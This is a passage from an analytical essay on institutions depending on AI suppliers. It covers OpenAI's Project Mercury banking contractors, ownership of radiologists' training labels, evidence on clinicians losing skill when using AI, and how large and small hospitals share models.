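*Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Microsoft sells the private computing environments and model-switching software that Nadella recommends. Alex Karp, who makes a similar argument, runs Palantir, which sells a competing version. Microsoft will also lose its exclusive access to OpenAI's models in the early 2030s, according to *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (The Irish Times, 2026). It therefore has good reason to want customers to treat models as interchangeable. But Microsoft also profits from the closed models Nadella warns about. It has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (Quartz, 2026).

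The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* adds that Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, has extensive access to a company's email and files. In a 2024 survey, about half of chief data officers had paused or restricted it over such concerns.

These points affect Nadella's remedy but don't refute his argument. He agreed in the Stratechery interview that the deep customisation he describes is possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models. A bank that moved its expertise from OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud might only change which company it depends on, an objection Waters also raises. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers fits Nadella's argument better than Microsoft's product does.

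A simpler argument for control is that a supplier's model can become unavailable, and it holds whether or not suppliers learn anything. In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and Nolan reports that companies then began to consider using more than one supplier. A hospital that held its own model's weights could have kept using that model during those 18 days.

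Nadella also complains that suppliers train on public data while restricting what customers do with a model's output. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to train "competing" AI models. They don't specify whether a hospital's internal scan-report model competes with Claude, so a hospital that wants Claude to draft its training labels should ask first.

### Project Mercury

Even if a contract stops a supplier from training on a bank's files, the supplier can still hire people who used to work there. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that more than 100 former investment bankers, from firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, were helping to train OpenAI's models in an effort called Project Mercury. Some business students at Harvard and MIT also took part.

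*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes how contractors produced spreadsheets for OpenAI. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took tests on financial statements and spreadsheet modelling. Those who passed earned $150 an hour. Each week they wrote a request in simple terms, such as to value a company before a stock market listing, and built the spreadsheet that a good analyst would produce in reply. They followed the industry's conventions, including those for margins and italics on percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections, which the contractor made before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts.

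OpenAI had to buy these examples because real deal spreadsheets rarely leave the banks that made them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Wall Street for AI Training Help*. The price was low for a company of OpenAI's size. If each spreadsheet took ten hours, it would cost $1,500, and 100 contractors making one a week for 50 weeks would produce 5,000 for $7.5 million. Thomson Reuters spent more than five times that amount on its legal model.

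In September 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks, which Morgan Stanley and Evercore helped develop. *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* presents it as a tool for research, modelling and client documents. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it trained the underlying model on Project Mercury's spreadsheets, but the product does much of the same work.

A bank that planned to fine-tune a model on skills common to all banks stands to lose, because a supplier can buy that knowledge without using the bank's records. Thousands of people know how to value a takeover target, for example. Judgement that only a few people share, such as what Bridgewater's investors think worth reading, is harder to buy. The supplier would have to find people who had worked there, and their confidentiality agreements might stop them from helping.

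OpenAI has tried a riskier way to collect expertise. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, it asked contractors to upload real work from past and present jobs, including the manager's request and the document they produced. The contractors, who may not own these documents, had to remove confidential material themselves. Lawyers quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* warn that this relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential.

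### Who owns a radiologist's labels?

Labelling takes little of a specialist's time. If a radiologist spends one minute on each of 5,000 reports, she needs about 83 hours, which at $200 an hour would cost the cancer centre less than $17,000. But she can work that fast only because of years of training, and the finished file records which changes she thinks matter.

Employers usually own what their staff produce at work. American and British copyright law both give employers the rights in works that employees create as part of their jobs, and many contracts say the same. A single label such as "progression" is probably too short for copyright, but the centre controls the file anyway. If the radiologist moves to another hospital, she must leave the labels behind but can still use her general skill and judgement. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that former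 employees may use the skill and knowledge they gained in a job, though not their old employer's trade secrets.

A fine-tuned model lets a hospital keep using part of a specialist's judgement after she leaves, and perhaps sell it. Ownership of that judgement therefore matters more than it did when the hospital lost it when she left.

Patent law has a precedent for extra payment. Ian Shanks invented a sensor in the 1980s while working for a Unilever company, and the technology later proved useful in glucose tests for people with diabetes. Unilever owned the patents, but British law entitles an employee to a fair share when a patent brings the employer an outstanding benefit. In 2019 the Supreme Court awarded Shanks £2 million. No such rule covers labels, and one would be hard to apply. If five radiologists label similar reports, removing one person's labels may hardly change the model, although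 removing all five sets would ruin it. So a payment to the whole department makes more sense than a royalty for each person. An employer can also argue that the salary already covers the work, which is reasonable if labelling was part of the job when the radiologist accepted it.

The centre could credit its labellers by name in the model's documentation, as journals credit authors. This would cost less than paying them. Some labellers would refuse to be named because a patient's lawyer could read the list.

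The most controversial claim specialists can make is to a veto over how the model is used. One radiologist should not be able to block a tool that helps patients, but she has a stronger case against uses she could not have expected, such as a sale to an outside company. Pathologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering objected to a deal of this kind with Paige.AI. Some workers already have a collective veto. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff performance, which would probably include a system that records who chose each label. Elsewhere, specialists have the most bargaining power before they start labelling, so that is the best time to agree on pay for their hours, credit, and who must approve a sale.

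### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

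Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the same group did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to become used to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Doctors miss more when they are tired or hurried, and the centres became much busier, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, 74 per cent more than before.

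Doctors who had the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because AI raised the detection rate from about 37 to 45 per cent in 44 randomised trials that Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined in 2024. The Polish figures could mean that doctors lost skill and the software only partly made up for it, or that the later patients had fewer growths or less thorough examinations. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse.

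In a later experiment, published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, tested people who were still learning. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The half with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Random assignment makes this firmer evidence than the Polish study, but the experiment covered one short session in a different profession.

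### Where will the next labels come from?

An institution that fine-tunes a model on its specialists' judgements needs specialists to label new examples whenever its practice changes. Specialists learn by making thousands of these judgements as juniors. If the model now makes them instead, fewer people will be able to correct it in ten years.

Finance may see this sooner than medicine. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product may threaten the role of junior analysts. When journalists asked whether banks would hire fewer of them, OpenAI's Nick Turley described the product as a way to make each employee more productive, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出金融版ChatGPT，瞄准华尔街初级银行家“饭碗”* (2026). But Project Mercury depended on people who had learned to build these spreadsheets in junior jobs. Each bank saves money by training fewer juniors and can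 hope to hire experienced people from its competitors, but this won't work if every bank does the same.

The labels can deteriorate even while the specialists are still there. If radiologists only check the model's output, the new labels mostly repeat the model's earlier answers. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

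Suppose the cancer centre's model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 reports. At those rates, experienced radiologists would correct about 46 of the errors and beginners about 20. The remaining 54 or 80 would enter the next training file as correct answers. Real errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones in the experiment, but the centre can't rely on review alone to keep its labels accurate.

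A hospital could instead have people read a random tenth of reports without the model, and use only those for training and testing. Junior radiologists could do many of these readings, with a senior radiologist checking them afterwards, so the work would train them as well as produce labels. The hospital would lose a tenth of the time the model saves. The problem is much smaller for models trained on recorded outcomes, such as readmissions.

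Some loss of skill may not matter. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns by hand, and accountants don't have to teach calculators new arithmetic. But when a model copies specialists' judgement, specialists are still needed whenever that judgement has to change.

### Large centres and small hospitals

Computing power seldom holds a small hospital back, since fine-tuning a small model such as MedSlice can take only an hour. Labelled data, engineers and testing are harder to afford. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to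 have run these checks. Poorer hospitals are therefore more likely to use somebody else's model and less likely to know whether it works on their patients.

Institutions can benefit from training a model together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 20 institutions around the world used federated learning to train a model that predicted how much oxygen patients would need. Dayan and colleagues (2021) report that the shared model's average AUROC was 16 per cent higher than that of models trained at a single site. However, the model predicted an outcome rather than an expert's judgement, so the institutions didn't have to agree on whose judgement to use.

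Who gains also depends on which institutions belong to shared projects. The Cancer AI Alliance began in 2024 with four leading American cancer centres and about $40 million in funding and services from technology companies. So far it has mostly connected institutions that were already well equipped. In Europe, hospitals may not transfer medical devices they make in-house, so a large hospital cannot simply give its model to a small one.

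A shared model also reflects its makers' habits, as hospitals abroad found with Watson for Oncology. It may fail where help is most needed, as NYU Langone's shared model did at the hospital with the fewest notes. A small hospital should therefore test a borrowed model on its own cases first. The centre that shares the model could also provide its labelling rules, so the hospital can see which of the centre's local choices it is adopting.

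Small hospitals might welcome the leak that Nadella warns about. If a supplier learned from the best cancer centres and sold the result to everyone, those centres would lose an advantage, but patients elsewhere would get better care. A hedge fund has to keep its judgement private to profit from it, whereas doctors have long been expected to publish what they learn. A hospital that keeps its model to itself therefore needs a better reason than competition. Protecting patients' privacy is a good reason to withhold the weights, but not the labelling rules or the test results.
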